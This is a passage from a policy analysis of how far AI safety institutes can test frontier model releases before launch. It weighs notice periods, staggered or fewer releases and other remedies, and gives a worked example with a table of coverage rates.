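| Illinois disclosure rule | Before or at each release | The developer | The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | No fixed test before each release | Funding not settled | OpenAI links its embedded assessments to the accord |

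### Fewer or better-spaced releases

With an agreed notice period, a developer tells the institute weeks ahead when it plans to launch and how many models to expect. The institute can then move people off research or borrow them from a partner. Notice is less useful than access, since the institute can't test a model without access to it, but notice is easier for a company to give. A notice system is failing if developers often move launches to earlier dates after the institute has booked its staff, which is quite likely when a rival launches early.

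Staggering launches would spread out the testers' work. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 22 September, and a two-week gap would have given testers time to run a standard test. Competitors that agreed on release dates might break competition law, so a government body would probably have to manage the schedule. Each company would still want to go first, and the schedule would no longer be working if "previews" began reaching large numbers of customers before the agreed date.

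Some people would argue that limited testing capacity is a reason to have fewer frontier models. Expert testers are scarce and better models need longer tests, so even a generous budget increases capacity slowly. Some releases can't be undone, and one badly tested model can do serious harm however well the others were tested. With fewer models, expert testers could immediately spend more time on each.

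In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, one or two leading developers produce a total of three models a year near the size of the largest training run. Two teams working all year could then spend almost 35 team-weeks on each model, enough for the deepest kind of test and several retests.

But fewer developers wouldn't necessarily mean fewer releases. Anthropic and OpenAI made 15 of the 19 launches in the 2026 table, so 79% would have remained if Google, Meta and xAI had all stopped releasing models. The table omits some intermediate models, but the two companies also made 18 of the five developers' 29 scored releases (62%) up to mid-August. With fewer rivals, they might slow down, or they might release more versions to serve the customers they had gained.

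Everyone would also depend more on the remaining companies. If there were only two and one withheld its models from an institute, the institute could be unable to test half of the frontier models. A flaw in one model would reach more users, and a government would find it harder to confront a supplier it couldn't replace.

This is a good argument against reducing the number of developers, but a weaker one against limiting how often each developer releases a model. Under such a limit, companies could keep using stronger models internally between launches. The coverage rate would improve, but more of the risk would come from internal use, which release testing doesn't cover. A sign of this would be a growing gap between the models a company's staff use and the ones it sells.

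### The remedies in a year of 25 releases

Suppose an institute has two teams, a full test takes three team-weeks, and developers make 25 releases in a year. Five never reach the institute. Of the other 20, eleven arrive one at a time and nine arrive together, 30 days before launch. Two teams have about 8.6 team-weeks in 30 days, enough to finish two of the nine. The institute also tests the eleven that arrive separately, so it tests 13 of the 25 releases, a coverage rate of 52%.

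| Remedy | Assumption | Tests before release | Change | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 13 | | 52% |
| Test only changes | Four of the nine are updates that need one team-week each | 16 | +3 | 64% |
| Automate more | A full test takes two team-weeks | 15 | +2 | 60% |
| Screen first | A screen takes one team-week; one model then needs two more | 17 | +4 | 68% |
| Divide domains with a partner | An equal partner does half of each test, and each accepts the other's results | 16 | +3 | 64% |
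| Accept private tests | One private team runs full tests before release | 14 | +1 | 56% |
| Yearly audit | The auditor checks the company's controls | 13 | 0 | 52% |
| Longer access | The nine arrive 60 days before launch, and the teams have cleared other work | 16 | +3 | 64% |
| Space launches evenly | The 20 available models arrive about 2.6 weeks apart | 20 | +7 | 80% |
| Fewer releases | 15 releases: three never arrive, five arrive together, seven separately | 9 | −4 | 60% |

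Spacing releases evenly helps most here because seven of the twelve untested releases come from one crowded month. In a year without such a month, it would not increase the number tested. Once releases are evenly spaced, the other time-saving remedies would not get any more of them tested, though they could still allow deeper tests.

The gain from screening depends on how many models in the crowded month need a closer look. Screening adds six tests if none do, four if one does, and only two if two do. So it saves the least time when the models are most worrying, and most of the tests it adds are light ones.

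With fewer releases, the number of tests falls from 13 to 9 and the number of untested models falls from 12 to 6. The share of models tested rises by only eight percentage points because the remaining launches are still clustered in time.

Using its own time better would not let the institute test the five models it never receives, but it could get results for them from someone else. If the partner received all five and tested them in quiet months, the total tested with divided domains would rise from 16 to 21.
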